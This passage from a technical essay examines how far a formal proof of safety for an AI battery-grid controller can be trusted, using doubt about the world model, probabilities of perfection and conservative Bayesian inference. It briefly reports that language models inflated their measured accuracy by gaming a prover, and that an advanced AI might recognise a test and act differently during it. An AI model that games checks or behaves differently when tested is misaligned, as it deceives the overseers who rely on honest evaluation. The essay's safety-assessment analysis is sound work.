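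The language models in this study, such as GPT-4o, were far behind the best of late 2026, so the error rates may be out of date, though some of the causes may last longer. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave language models faulty programs along with the written requirements. Some of the resulting specifications let the faulty program pass, more often because the fault had misled the language model than because the specification was too weak. The person or AI system that writes the battery specification should therefore not see the controller. *LiveFMBench* (2026) also found that AI systems still failed to produce correct specifications, and Wang and colleagues cite it as showing that models inflated their measured accuracy by gaming the prover.

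### Telling an informative proof from an empty one

The assessor can begin by trying to prove, with the verifier, claims that should be false, such as that no state of the modelled grid is a blackout, or that no level of demand satisfies the proof's assumptions. If either proof succeeds, the certificate is worthless. If both attempts fail, the developer should still produce an example of a modelled blackout, because a verifier can fail to prove something that is true. These checks take little time, but they would have caught only a small share of the faulty specifications in the study by Wang and colleagues.

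A stronger check is to submit controllers known to be dangerous. An outside team might write one that discharges every battery at once and another that responds in the wrong direction to a frequency drop. The team should also reconstruct the control settings that preceded real blackouts. In each case, the world model should produce a blackout, and the developer should be able to show how it unfolds. If the verifier certifies a dangerous controller, the team has found a hazard missing from the model or the specification.

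Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to specifications. They made 943 small changes, each in a known direction, to specifications that matched the reference, and checked whether their concrete tests detected them. The changes that matter most for safety are those that make a specification cover fewer situations or guarantee less about the output. The tests, which were built for this purpose, caught 391 of the 394 changes that narrowed the situations covered but only 334 of the 415 that weakened guarantees, missing about one in five of the latter.

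At least some of the dangerous controllers should come from sources other than the developer's own specification or list of hazards. In *VerusEval*, the tests and comparisons both relied on the same reference specifications. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious reference specifications and judged 36 to be probably defective. After one of these was repaired, ten of the 11 specifications that had failed against it passed.

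The developer should also set aside recordings of real disturbances before anyone starts to tune the model or search for a controller. If engineers consult a recording after every failed proof, they gradually fit the model and controller to it. If they revise the world model 20 times before a proof succeeds, and each revision has a 1% chance of removing a real hazard from the model, the chance that at least one revision does so is about 18%. The assessor should ask for a log of failed proofs and the changes engineers made after each one, and test the final model on recordings that nobody has used.

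Another weakness of old recordings is that they show the grid as human operators ran it. The results from *WoVR* suggest that the most useful comparisons come from the states the new controller brings the system into. The company could let the controller run a few batteries, with strict limits on their power, and check the model's predictions in the states it reaches.

It also helps to look closely at the simulated runs in which the controller does surprisingly well. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, point out that people who see an agent reach its goal by passing through a wall may prefer that run when asked which run does the task better, but will reject it when asked which is more realistic. In their experiments, a program made the judgements instead of people. With 1,600 judgements of realism, concentrated where the model was least certain, a learned model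 of a ten-by-ten maze improved from 87.6% to 97.2% accuracy. Grid engineers could review the controller's best runs in the same way, asking only whether a real grid would behave like that.

Suppose the battery controller's proof passes all these checks. If a proof would pass them 95% of the time when the model is adequate and 30% of the time when it is inadequate, the probability that the model is inadequate falls from 5.8% to about 1.9%. The assessor can then keep 0.02 as the working value of d. Without the checks, 0.058 would be the better figure.

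## Combining a chance of perfection with operating experience

Once the battery controller is in service, every year without a blackout is evidence about the controller and its world model. How much confidence that evidence justifies depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. A proof gives the assessor some reason to believe that the controller will never cause a blackout.

### Perfection and small failure rates

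Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a system *perfect* if it will never have a critical failure, however much it is used. A program with a valid proof can still be imperfect, because its specification may be wrong. The *probability of perfection* is the assessor's probability that the system will never have a critical failure in real operation, so it already accounts for doubt about the model. If a proof showed that harm was impossible in the world model, and the assessor was 98% sure that the proof applied to the real grid, the probability of perfection would be at least 98%. It could be higher, because the system might never fail even if the model was inadequate.

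A system with a 98% probability of perfection has at least a 98% chance of surviving any number of demands, whereas one that fails on 2% of demands has less than a 2% chance of surviving 200. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will survive them all, an assessor who relies on a failure rate has to show that the rate is at most about one in 100,000. A 90% probability of perfection gives at least as much assurance, whether the system faces 10,000 demands or a million.

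Few regulators would accept a probability of perfection by itself. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of flight software that has a 90% chance of being free of catastrophic faults, but would fail on 1% of flights if it had any, so the chance of a catastrophe on the first flight would be one in 1,000. The assessor therefore also needs evidence about how an imperfect system would behave, much as the total-risk formula needs a value for h.

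The battery controller's proof bounds the chance of a blackout at one in a million per year, so it does not strictly support a claim of perfection. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) deals with this by calling a system *quasi-perfect* if its failure probability is below some level ε, chosen so that the system will probably never fail in its lifetime. For example, a reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. With ε at 0.0001, it would have about a 99% chance of handling all 100 without failing. The battery controller's proof allows at most a 0.005% chance of a blackout over 50 years, so the assessor can be at least 98% confident that the controller is quasi-perfect.

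### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a reactor with two protection systems, or *channels*, either of which can shut it down safely. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody thought a claim that it was perfect would be plausible. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and its engineers might have claimed that it had no design faults.

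Let p_A be the probability that the ordinary channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simpler channel, B, is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby bound the failure probability of the whole system in three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect channel never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. An imperfect B might still work on some demands when A fails. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it never does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
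3. Whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. For someone who already knows p_A, learning that B is imperfect would not change the chance that A fails on the next demand. The probability of both is therefore the product of the two.

This gives

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

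The usual objection to multiplying is that two channels tend to fail on the same demands. Suppose two ordinary channels each fail on 10% of the hardest 1% of demands and never on the rest. Each has an overall failure probability of 0.001, and multiplying these gives one in a million. But even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both channels fail on 1% of those demands. The true probability that both fail is therefore 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the product. Experiments with separately written programs have confirmed that engineers cannot assume independent failures.

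Littlewood and Rushby's bound does not need that assumption, because step 2 already assumes the worst possible correlation between the channels' failures, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

### Dependence in the assessor's beliefs

In practice the assessor does not know p_A or p_B, and may have reasons to revise both together. If channel A does unexpectedly badly in tests, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the system had to do, in which case channel B may also be wrong.

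Suppose the developers are equally likely to have understood the task well, so that p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.001, or badly, so that p_A is 0.0019 and p_B is 0.019. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the product is about 0.000018, nearly twice the product of the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a link is a fault common to both channels, such as a misread requirement or a shared sensor. They give that possibility its own probability, C, and assume that the system is certain to fail if it is true. The bound becomes

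C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates if there is no common fault. They suggest 0.00001 for C, which is also the recommended limit for claims about common faults in British nuclear plants. With 0.001 and 0.01 for the other two, the total is about 0.00002. Improving both channels to 0.0001 would reduce the product to one in 100 million, but the total would stay just above 0.00001.

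Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, calculate the worst result that any link between the assessor's beliefs about the channels could produce. The assessor therefore states a belief about each channel separately and doesn't have to estimate the link. To find the confidence in the whole system, they multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.00001, and 95% confident that p_B is below 0.01, can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in ten million.

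The same beliefs give a very poor bound on the probability of failure itself, about 0.05. In the worst case, the 5% doubts about the two channels coincide, and the system is then certain to fail. As with the total-risk formula at h = 1, the doubt sets the risk and the strength of the claim hardly matters. The bound improves greatly if the assessor can also rule out extreme values. If p_A is certainly no worse than 0.001 and p_B certainly no worse than 0.1, Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula gives about 0.000005. (They print 0.00001 because of a slip in one term.)

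Zhao and colleagues extend both results to a quasi-perfect channel. If B is quasi-perfect, it fails with probability at most ε, and the whole system cannot do worse than that. The two-channel bound becomes

ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

where p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. Setting ε to zero gives back the original theorem. With ε at one in ten million and the same 95% beliefs about the two channels, the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below about two in ten million.

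A further advantage of quasi-perfection is that confidence in it can keep growing as a channel builds up a clean record. In the worst case, even an unlimited clean record leaves only modest confidence in perfection, because a perfect program and one that fails once in a billion demands will probably have the same record. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, as the record grows from 100,000 clean demands to ten million, the upper bound on the probability that B is imperfect stays at 0.76, while the upper bound on the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, with ε at one in a million, falls from 0.74 to 0.00014. With shorter records, the original version sometimes gives the better bound, and an assessor may use whichever is lower because both are conservative.

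A reviewer asked Zhao and colleagues whether assessors who could not describe their full beliefs would be any happier to supply a few percentiles, since the legal consequences of a mistake would be the same. They replied that supplying percentiles is still hard but considerably simpler, and that an assessor who cannot do even this should decline to make a claim.

### Two channels that share a world model

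Suppose the grid company adds an emergency system with two channels, either of which can safely freeze the batteries' output. The complex channel fails in one of every 1,000 emergencies. The simple channel has a proof, but also a 1% chance of being imperfect for reasons unrelated to the world model. Multiplying these two probabilities gives one in 100,000.

If the engineers used the same world model to decide what counts as an emergency in both channels, neither channel accounts for a hazard that the model omits. The assessor's doubt about the world model, 0.011, then belongs in C, and the bound rises to about 0.011, more than a thousand times the product. This bound assumes that both channels fail in every emergency if the model is inadequate. If both would fail in only 5% of emergencies, the shared model would still contribute 0.00055, or 55 times the product. A better proof of the simple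 channel would barely change either figure.

Aircraft have had similar problems. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system put the one it judged healthier in charge, but that computer could not send out its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer used its readings only if both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a single mistaken idea of what made a control computer healthy.

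In another case, software worked exactly as its designers had specified. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong standard for the properties a monitor checks. They call these properties "internal models of an external reality", which may work better in some situations than in others. This is a reason for caution about turning doubt about a model into a probability of perfection. Doing so is reasonable if the world model is probably adequate for every disturbance the grid will face. But if the assessor expects the model to be right about most disturbances and wrong about a few,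 a channel that relies on it is almost certainly imperfect. p_B is then close to 1, and the theorem gives little more than the failure probability of channel A.

### One system with a clean record

Most systems have no backup that might be perfect. For a single system, Strigini and Povyakalo combine the probability that it is perfect with its record of failure-free operation.

Let P be the probability of perfection before the system enters service. If the system is imperfect, suppose that it fails on each demand with probability x. After n independent demands without a failure, Bayes' rule gives the chance of failure on the next one:

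(1 − P) x (1 − x)^n / (P + (1 − P)(1 − x)^n)

The numerator is the probability that the system is imperfect, survives n demands and then fails. The denominator is the probability that it survives the n demands, whether perfect or not.

The assessor has no good way to choose x, but does not need to. With P at 0.9 and n at 1,000, different values of x give:

| Failure probability if imperfect (x) | Chance that an imperfect system survives 1,000 demands | Chance of failure on the next demand |
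|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.00000005 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.000039 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.000009 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.000001 |

A very unreliable system would almost certainly have failed already, and a very reliable one is unlikely to fail on the next demand. The worst case lies between them, at an x of just over one in 1,000, where the chance of failure on the next demand is about 0.00004. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading belief over several values of x cannot give a worse prediction than the worst single value. The assessor can therefore state the bound without defending any opinion about how an imperfect system would behave.

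A slightly more cautious version is easy to calculate by hand:

(1 − P) / (P × e × n)

where e is about 2.718. The bound falls in proportion to the length of the record, so ten times as many clean demands make it ten times smaller.

This method is called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, then considers every full set of beliefs consistent with those and takes the worst conclusion that any of them gives.

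The method gives no useful bound if the assessor has no confidence in perfection and no other prior information. With P at zero, the formula reduces to x, which could be almost 1. A clean record is informative only if the assessor already gave some probability to the system being good, because Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of something the assessor has ruled out. An assessor who was certain from the start that the system failed 99% of the time would have to attribute the clean record to extreme luck.

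Some engineers fill the gap by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) does this and calls the starting point generally conservative. After 1,000 clean demands it gives a chance of failure of about 0.001, which is more cautious than 0.00004. But Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using the same assumption for the imperfect case alone, alongside a probability of perfection. There, an assumption that looks pessimistic before the system enters service can make later predictions far too optimistic. It implies that an imperfect system would probably fail almost at once, so a short clean record seems to prove that the system is perfect. With P at 0.9, 1,000 clean demands would give a chance of failure of about one in nine million, roughly 350 times lower than the worst case of 0.00004.

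The method also applies to longer periods. Suppose a car model's safety system has a 50% probability of perfection and the fleet has run for a year without a failure. The worst-case chance of another year without a failure is then about 83%. With a 90% probability of perfection, it is about 97%. The record helps less with predictions over longer periods, and in the long run the worst-case chance falls towards the probability of perfection.

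### The battery controller in service

The assessor's 98% confidence that the controller is quasi-perfect can serve as P, and each year on the grid can count as one demand. The table gives the worst-case chance of a blackout in the following year. The small risk that the proof allows would add at most about 0.000001 to that chance.

| Clean years so far | Worst-case risk in the next year |
|---|---|
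| 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.0007 |
| 75 | 0.0001 |

The top row is the familiar result for h = 1. After ten clean years, the worst case is below the assessor's original estimate of 0.001, and the calculation does not use h. By this calculation, the controller would need about 75 clean years to meet the regulator's tolerance of one blackout in 10,000 years. If the assessor had kept the higher model doubt of 0.058 that followed the search for a proof, the later figures would be about three times as high, and the controller would need more than 200 clean years.

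If the company runs the controller on 25 grids for three years, it can't count the results as 75 independent years of experience with one system. Each grid has its own lines and equipment, so it needs its own world model, which may be adequate on one grid and not on another. The years would also not be independent, because a mild winter could reduce the strain on all 25 grids at once. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to results that depend on one another. In its example on autonomous vehicles, consecutive failures require more testing to restore confidence than the same number of failures spread out.

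The argument no longer holds if the controller causes a single blackout, because the probability of perfection then falls to zero. An assessor with no other evidence about imperfect systems would have to assume that the controller is very unreliable. One failure does not strictly refute a claim of quasi-perfection, but it is so unlikely if the claim is true that the assessor should stop relying on the claim. Strigini and Povyakalo see this fragility as an advantage, because it matches what people normally do when a supposedly faultless product fails, which is to withdraw it until they have found the cause.

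The starting figure of 98% also needs support, and a developer's earlier products can provide some. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating experience of similar systems for this purpose. But an earlier product that never failed was not certainly perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest claiming only that its failure probability was very close to zero, which is the idea behind quasi-perfection. They admit that general evidence about how often development methods produce faultless software is not widely available. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test the whole chain of reasoning, from software standards to confidence in perfection to predictions of failure-free operation.

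### When future demands differ from past ones

All these calculations assume that the system and the chance of meeting each kind of situation stay the same. Ten years without incident on the battery grid would be weak evidence about the next ten if the number of batteries tripled or heatwaves became much more common. A claim of perfection is more robust, since a system that handles every possible demand correctly will still do so if some become more frequent. But it also fails if new kinds of demand appear.

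Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much of an old operating record still counts as evidence after conditions change. In their example, an autonomous vehicle has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will drive there in spring and summer with the same software. Difficult conditions make up 14% of situations in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones. The assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle is at least as safe in the warmer months as in the colder ones, and 80% confident, for each season, that it fails in at most one situation in 10,000.

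The claim is that the system fails in at most one in 1,000 situations during the warmer months. After 200 situations without a failure in the new season, the worst-case confidence in this claim is 84.4% if the winter record is ignored. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises it to 89.9%. Those 1,000 situations raise confidence about as much as 120 more in the new season would, even though the new conditions are probably easier. Further winter driving would add less and less, because the assessor's prior beliefs limit the confidence it can give, including the 10% doubt that the seasons compare as expected.

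The same discount would probably be severe for a battery controller moved to another region, because the assessor might have little reason to think conditions there were easier. Retraining the controller would change its software, whereas Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues hold the software fixed and leave updates to future work.

### Conservative inference for autonomous vehicles

Researchers have tried this method mainly on autonomous vehicles, because nobody can drive enough miles before launch to demonstrate a very low rate of fatal accidents. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied it to the probabilities of a fatality and of a crash per mile. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adopted the approach and noted that fairly high prior confidence in a vehicle could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount. The safety case then depends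 as much on the prior confidence as on the miles driven, so an assessor should examine that confidence at least as closely.

The way engineers record failures can also change the result. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. Two assessors both believe that the monitor's total failure probability cannot be below some tiny value, and both see one failure after a long run without failures. The assessor who knows only that a failure occurred can regain 95% confidence after enough further failure-free decisions, but the one who knows which type it was never can, because in the worst case a good monitor would almost never fail in that way.

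The less detailed log therefore supports the more optimistic claim, even though both assessors reason conservatively. Confidence can rise again if the assessor can also justify a minimum probability for each type of failure. Salako and Muhammad add that successive decisions are at best approximately independent. The grid company should likewise log how each near miss began and which protection stopped it, as well as whether the lights stayed on.

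Salako and Muhammad also describe *confidence bootstrapping*, a method by Bishop and colleagues for introducing autonomous vehicles in stages. The operator limits exposure at first, and each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction for the next. The battery company could likewise begin with a few batteries and add more as they operated safely. But a controller with only a few batteries may be unable to cause a wide-area blackout. Its early record would be good evidence about how the batteries respond to commands but would reveal almost nothing about whether the full fleet could start a cascade.

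## Judging whether model uncertainty swamps the proof

The battery controller's proof bound is one in a million per year, but the controller's total risk is about one in a thousand. Doubt about the model accounts for almost all of that total, so the bound is *swamped*, meaning that tightening it would hardly change the risk. Whether the existing proof was worth the money depends on how dangerous the controller would have been without it. An assessor should therefore judge the existing proof's contribution separately from the benefit of a tighter one.

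### What a tighter bound would add

If the developer spent another year reducing q from one in a million to one in a billion, the total-risk formula shows that R would fall from 0.00100098 to just above 0.001, a reduction of about 0.1%. Halving d instead would halve R.

However small q becomes, R cannot fall below dh. This *floor* is 0.001 per year for the battery controller. Tightening the bound reduces only the other part of R, (1 − d)q, which suggests a rule for when to stop. If the developer is content for the bound to contribute a tenth of the total risk, (1 − d)q can be as large as a ninth of dh:

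q ≤ dh / (9(1 − d))

For the battery controller, the right-hand side is about 0.00011, so the developer could have stopped at a bound of one in 9,000 per year. The actual bound is more than 100 times tighter.

The choice of a tenth is arbitrary, but comparing what a month of work on the proof or the model would achieve leads to the same advice. Another month on the proof could reduce R by at most 0.00000098, even if it brought q to zero. A month on the model would reduce R by as much if it lowered d from 0.02 to 0.01998, and almost any informative test of the batteries should lower d by more than that.

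The regulator's tolerance gives another reason to stop tightening the proof's bound. If the floor is above the tolerated risk, no bound is small enough to bring the total risk within the tolerance. The tolerance is one blackout in 10,000 years, and the floor is ten times that. If the developer lowered the floor to 0.00005, a bound of about 0.00005 would be enough, and the existing proof would meet it easily.

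This reasoning applies to making q smaller, but a developer can improve a proof in other ways. For example, the engineers could prove their bound for a wider range of battery responses. The bound would probably be weaker, but the proof would be more likely to apply to the real grid. If q rose tenfold, to 0.00001, while d fell from 0.02 to 0.015, R would be about 0.00076, roughly a quarter lower than before, so the assessor should prefer the weaker bound.

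The developer should recalculate the stopping point whenever d or h changes. With the most optimistic values for the monitor and fallback, h was 0.00725, which puts the stopping point at about 0.000016. The existing bound is still tighter than necessary. It would contribute a tenth of the total risk only if the floor fell to about 0.000009.

### What the proof adds over no proof

To find out what the proof has contributed, the assessor needs one more number. The *unverified risk*, u, is the probability of harm if the model is adequate but nobody has proved anything about the controller. It covers design errors that a proof would have ruled out, such as a controller that discharges the batteries too fast when two lines fail together. With u in place of q, the total risk is

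(1 − d)u + dh

If u is 0.01 per year, this comes to 0.0098 + 0.001, or 0.0108. The proof has cut the risk about elevenfold, even though model uncertainty swamps its bound. That reduction could easily decide whether the regulator approves the controller. If human operators would cause a blackout with probability 0.002 per year, the unverified controller would be more than five times as dangerous as the operators, and the verified one would be half as dangerous.

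A much weaker proof would have reduced the total risk nearly as much. With a bound of one in 9,000, the total risk would be about 0.0011, nearly ten times lower than without a proof.

The value of u is invented, but old figures on software faults suggest it is not absurd. *Limits to dependability assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) cites an estimate of 1.4 safety-critical faults per thousand lines in the software of the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. At that rate, a controller with 36,000 lines of code would have about 50 faults. The paper also cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years. Fifty faults that rare, each causing a blackout whenever it appeared, would give a u of 0.01 per year. This calculation is crude because more frequent faults would add to u until testing found them, many faults could never black out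 a region, and an AI controller's worst errors may come from its training rather than its code.

When the bound is swamped, the proof divides the total risk by about

1 + (1 − d)u / dh

This expression does not contain q. How much the proof contributes depends on how u compares with the floor. The table shows the factor by which the proof reduces the total risk, with q fixed at one in a million.

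| d | h | Floor (dh) | u = 0.0001 | u = 0.001 | u = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 4.8 | 39 | 380 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.00025 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 41 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 11 | 98 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The proof reduces the total risk little when the unverified risk is well below the floor. With d at 0.10, h at 0.05 and u at 0.0001, the reduction is about 2%. With the same u but d and h both at 0.005, the proof cuts the total risk by a factor of nearly five.

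#### Could simulation replace the proof?

The developer can also reduce u without a proof by running the controller in the world model many times. With ten serious disturbances a year, 4,602 clean tests would support a u of about 0.01 with 99% confidence. A developer with a fast simulator could probably do about 460,000 runs, which would support a u of 0.0001 if all were clean. The proof would then reduce the total risk by only about 9%.

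This seems to be the best practical argument against a proof for a system like the battery controller. Neither simulated tests nor the proof can find the world model's faults, and the tests may be cheaper.

However, random tests cover only situations the developer knows how to sample. The engineers proved their bound for any demand up to a ceiling, including awkward sequences that a random generator might never produce. Attackers also look for the rare inputs that random tests miss. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that an advanced AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. If any of these applies, a long record of clean simulations does not show that u is small. If none applies, the assessor should ask the developer what the proof adds to the simulations.

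### Is h the same with and without the proof?

Each of these comparisons uses the same h for the verified and the unverified controller. That is probably wrong, though it is hard to say in which direction.

Work on a proof can lower h. When a proof attempt fails, engineers often find a design error and fix it, and the fix may help even if the world model is inadequate. An unverified controller on a badly modelled grid would have design errors as well as the problems caused by the model. If those errors raised its h from 0.05 to 0.06, its total risk would be 0.0110 instead of 0.0108, so the effect is small here.

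The search for a provable controller can also raise h, because it can select a controller that exploits the model's mistakes. If h is 0.2 for the verified controller and still 0.05 for the unverified one, the verified controller's risk is about 0.004, and the proof reduces risk by a factor of less than three instead of eleven. But the developer would probably have tuned an unverified controller in the same world model, and that controller would exploit many of the same mistakes. With h at 0.2 for both controllers, the proof reduces the risk from 0.0138 to 0.0040, a factor of about 3.4.

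People may also behave differently once they have a certificate. The company might let a verified controller switch more power, or cut the number of operators trained to take over from it. Either decision would increase the harm from an inadequate model.

Since these effects are difficult to estimate, the assessor can calculate how large h would have to be for the proof to do more harm than good. With u at 0.01, the verified controller's h would have to rise from 0.05 to about 0.54. That seems unlikely, so the proof is very probably worth having. With u at 0.001, h would only have to rise to about 0.10. A company that relaxed its other precautions could easily double h, which would cancel the proof's benefit. The assessor can guard against this by making approval conditional on the power limits and the operators' training.

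### The dispute over guarantees

Supporters and critics of pursuing such guarantees for AI systems in general agree that the guarantees are relative to a model, but disagree about how good the models can be and how dangerous AI systems will be without proofs.

#### The case for guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues mainly that u will be too high. Testers evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper predicts that this problem will get worse as systems become more capable. It also notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but that the failure rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

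The bridge example shows that a quantitative understanding of a system can make it far safer. But the engineers achieved this with better models of loads and materials, not with machine-checked proofs, so the example supports funding world models at least as much as funding verifiers.

The paper's definition of a guaranteed safe system also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Meeting this condition would remove much of the doubt about the model, but a certificate can't show whether it has been met, so a developer could sincerely believe that a system met the definition and be wrong.

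Max Tegmark, one of the paper's authors, goes further in a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, where he proposes that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is. The analogy seems reasonable for R but not for q. Regulators get their figures for drugs largely from trials on patients, whereas q describes a mathematical model. A law that required only a small q would reward developers for leaving hazards out of their models.

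#### The critics

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs will not provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. One of Dickson's examples is the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal bugs, but the tool did not address the physics of landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. By that estimate, even perfect verification of the software would leave about 80% of the risk.

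If these shares add up, perfect verification would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to 40%. Many people would pay for that on an expensive spacecraft, and Dickson agrees that such tools are worth developing. The example shows that a proof can leave most of the risk in place, which is a good reason not to call it a guarantee of success but a much weaker reason not to do the proof. For the battery controller, by contrast, design errors inside the model account for about 91% of the risk without a proof.

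Dickson's more serious objection is that nobody can build adequate models for the threats that matter most. To predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, a developer would have to simulate years of a human body's functioning. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson expects similar difficulties with misinformation, because nobody can know in advance how people will use a chatbot's answer.

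A critical comment published with Dickson's essay replies that the actual proposals are narrower. For example, engineers might prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens, without simulating a body. Other supporters would use a cautious model that treats as dangerous every viral protein that could help a virus enter a human cell. Such a model would forbid some useful medicines along with the pathogens.

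Both replies lower d by making the claim easier to satisfy. A ban on known pathogens leaves out new ones, so somebody still has to estimate the risk from those. A cautious model may rule out so many actions that nobody wants to use the system. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether any claims are both useful and provable, which probably varies by domain. Power grids look fairly promising because engineers have equations for most of their parts. Supporters mostly do not propose such proofs for chatbots. If d were 0.9 for a chatbot, with h and u as in the battery example, a proof would cut the total risk by only about 2%.

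Supporters and critics sometimes disagree less than they seem to. Dickson says the claims would be much more reasonable if researchers wanted only rough estimates of failure rates, and the total-risk formula turns a proof into such an estimate. Dickson objects that even a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen is a poor substitute for a guarantee that the machine will never make one. That is fair, but society already accepts a low rate of blackouts, so an honest estimate for a grid controller can still be useful.

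In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likewise says "I am not against formal verification" and favours a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers overclaim. Critics have also asked why anyone who believes in a guarantee would need to monitor the system. The proof reduces u to q while the monitor reduces h, so a developer who expected the model to be wrong sometimes would want both. But it would then be misleading to call the proof alone a guarantee.

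#### Littlewood on extreme claims

Engineers had a similar argument about aircraft long before the current interest in AI. Flight-control software was supposed to have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour, and Littlewood recalls a regulator who believed the Airbus A320's system met this. Littlewood also saw a railway signalling system with an apparent requirement of one failure in a trillion hours, or about 114 million years. Littlewood thinks a rigorous argument would justify very little confidence in either claim, and conjectures that doubt about assumptions is harder to deal with than weak evidence.

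This supports the critics' view that a tiny q deserves little attention by itself. But the same talk also contains evidence against too much pessimism. The A320 family eventually had a low accident rate, and Airbus says that software did not directly cause any of the family's early accidents. One estimate puts the rate of accidents caused by aircraft software at about one in ten million hours per system. That rate is a hundred times higher than the target, but far lower than anyone could have demonstrated before the aircraft flew. A system may still be quite safe when an assessor has little confidence in an extreme claim about it, because h may be small.

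Under Littlewood's standard, the builder should demonstrate high confidence in a way that third parties can accept. The battery developer cannot currently do this for a claimed risk of one in a million per year. Doing it for a claim of one in 1,000 is much easier, and the proof is an important part of that case.

### What cheaper proofs change

Most of the arguments about guarantees assumed that proofs took a lot of work. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued that AI would make verification much less work, partly because a proof checker will reject any nonsense a language model writes.

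Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years; EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see if any make it crash. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, within a model of the processor and the operating system.

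#### More systems can have a proof

The clearest benefit is that many more developers can replace u with q. If every company with a controller like the battery controller could obtain a proof in a few weeks, each might get something like the elevenfold reduction, even though model uncertainty would swamp all their bounds.

The work on these libraries also suggests that u is not negligible for well-tested software. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed. One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a library for reading structured text, that could let certain inputs overflow the program's memory. Many of these errors might never have caused trouble in ordinary use, but a fault that random tests almost never trigger can still be dangerous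 because attackers deliberately look for inputs that trigger it.

#### The model still has to match

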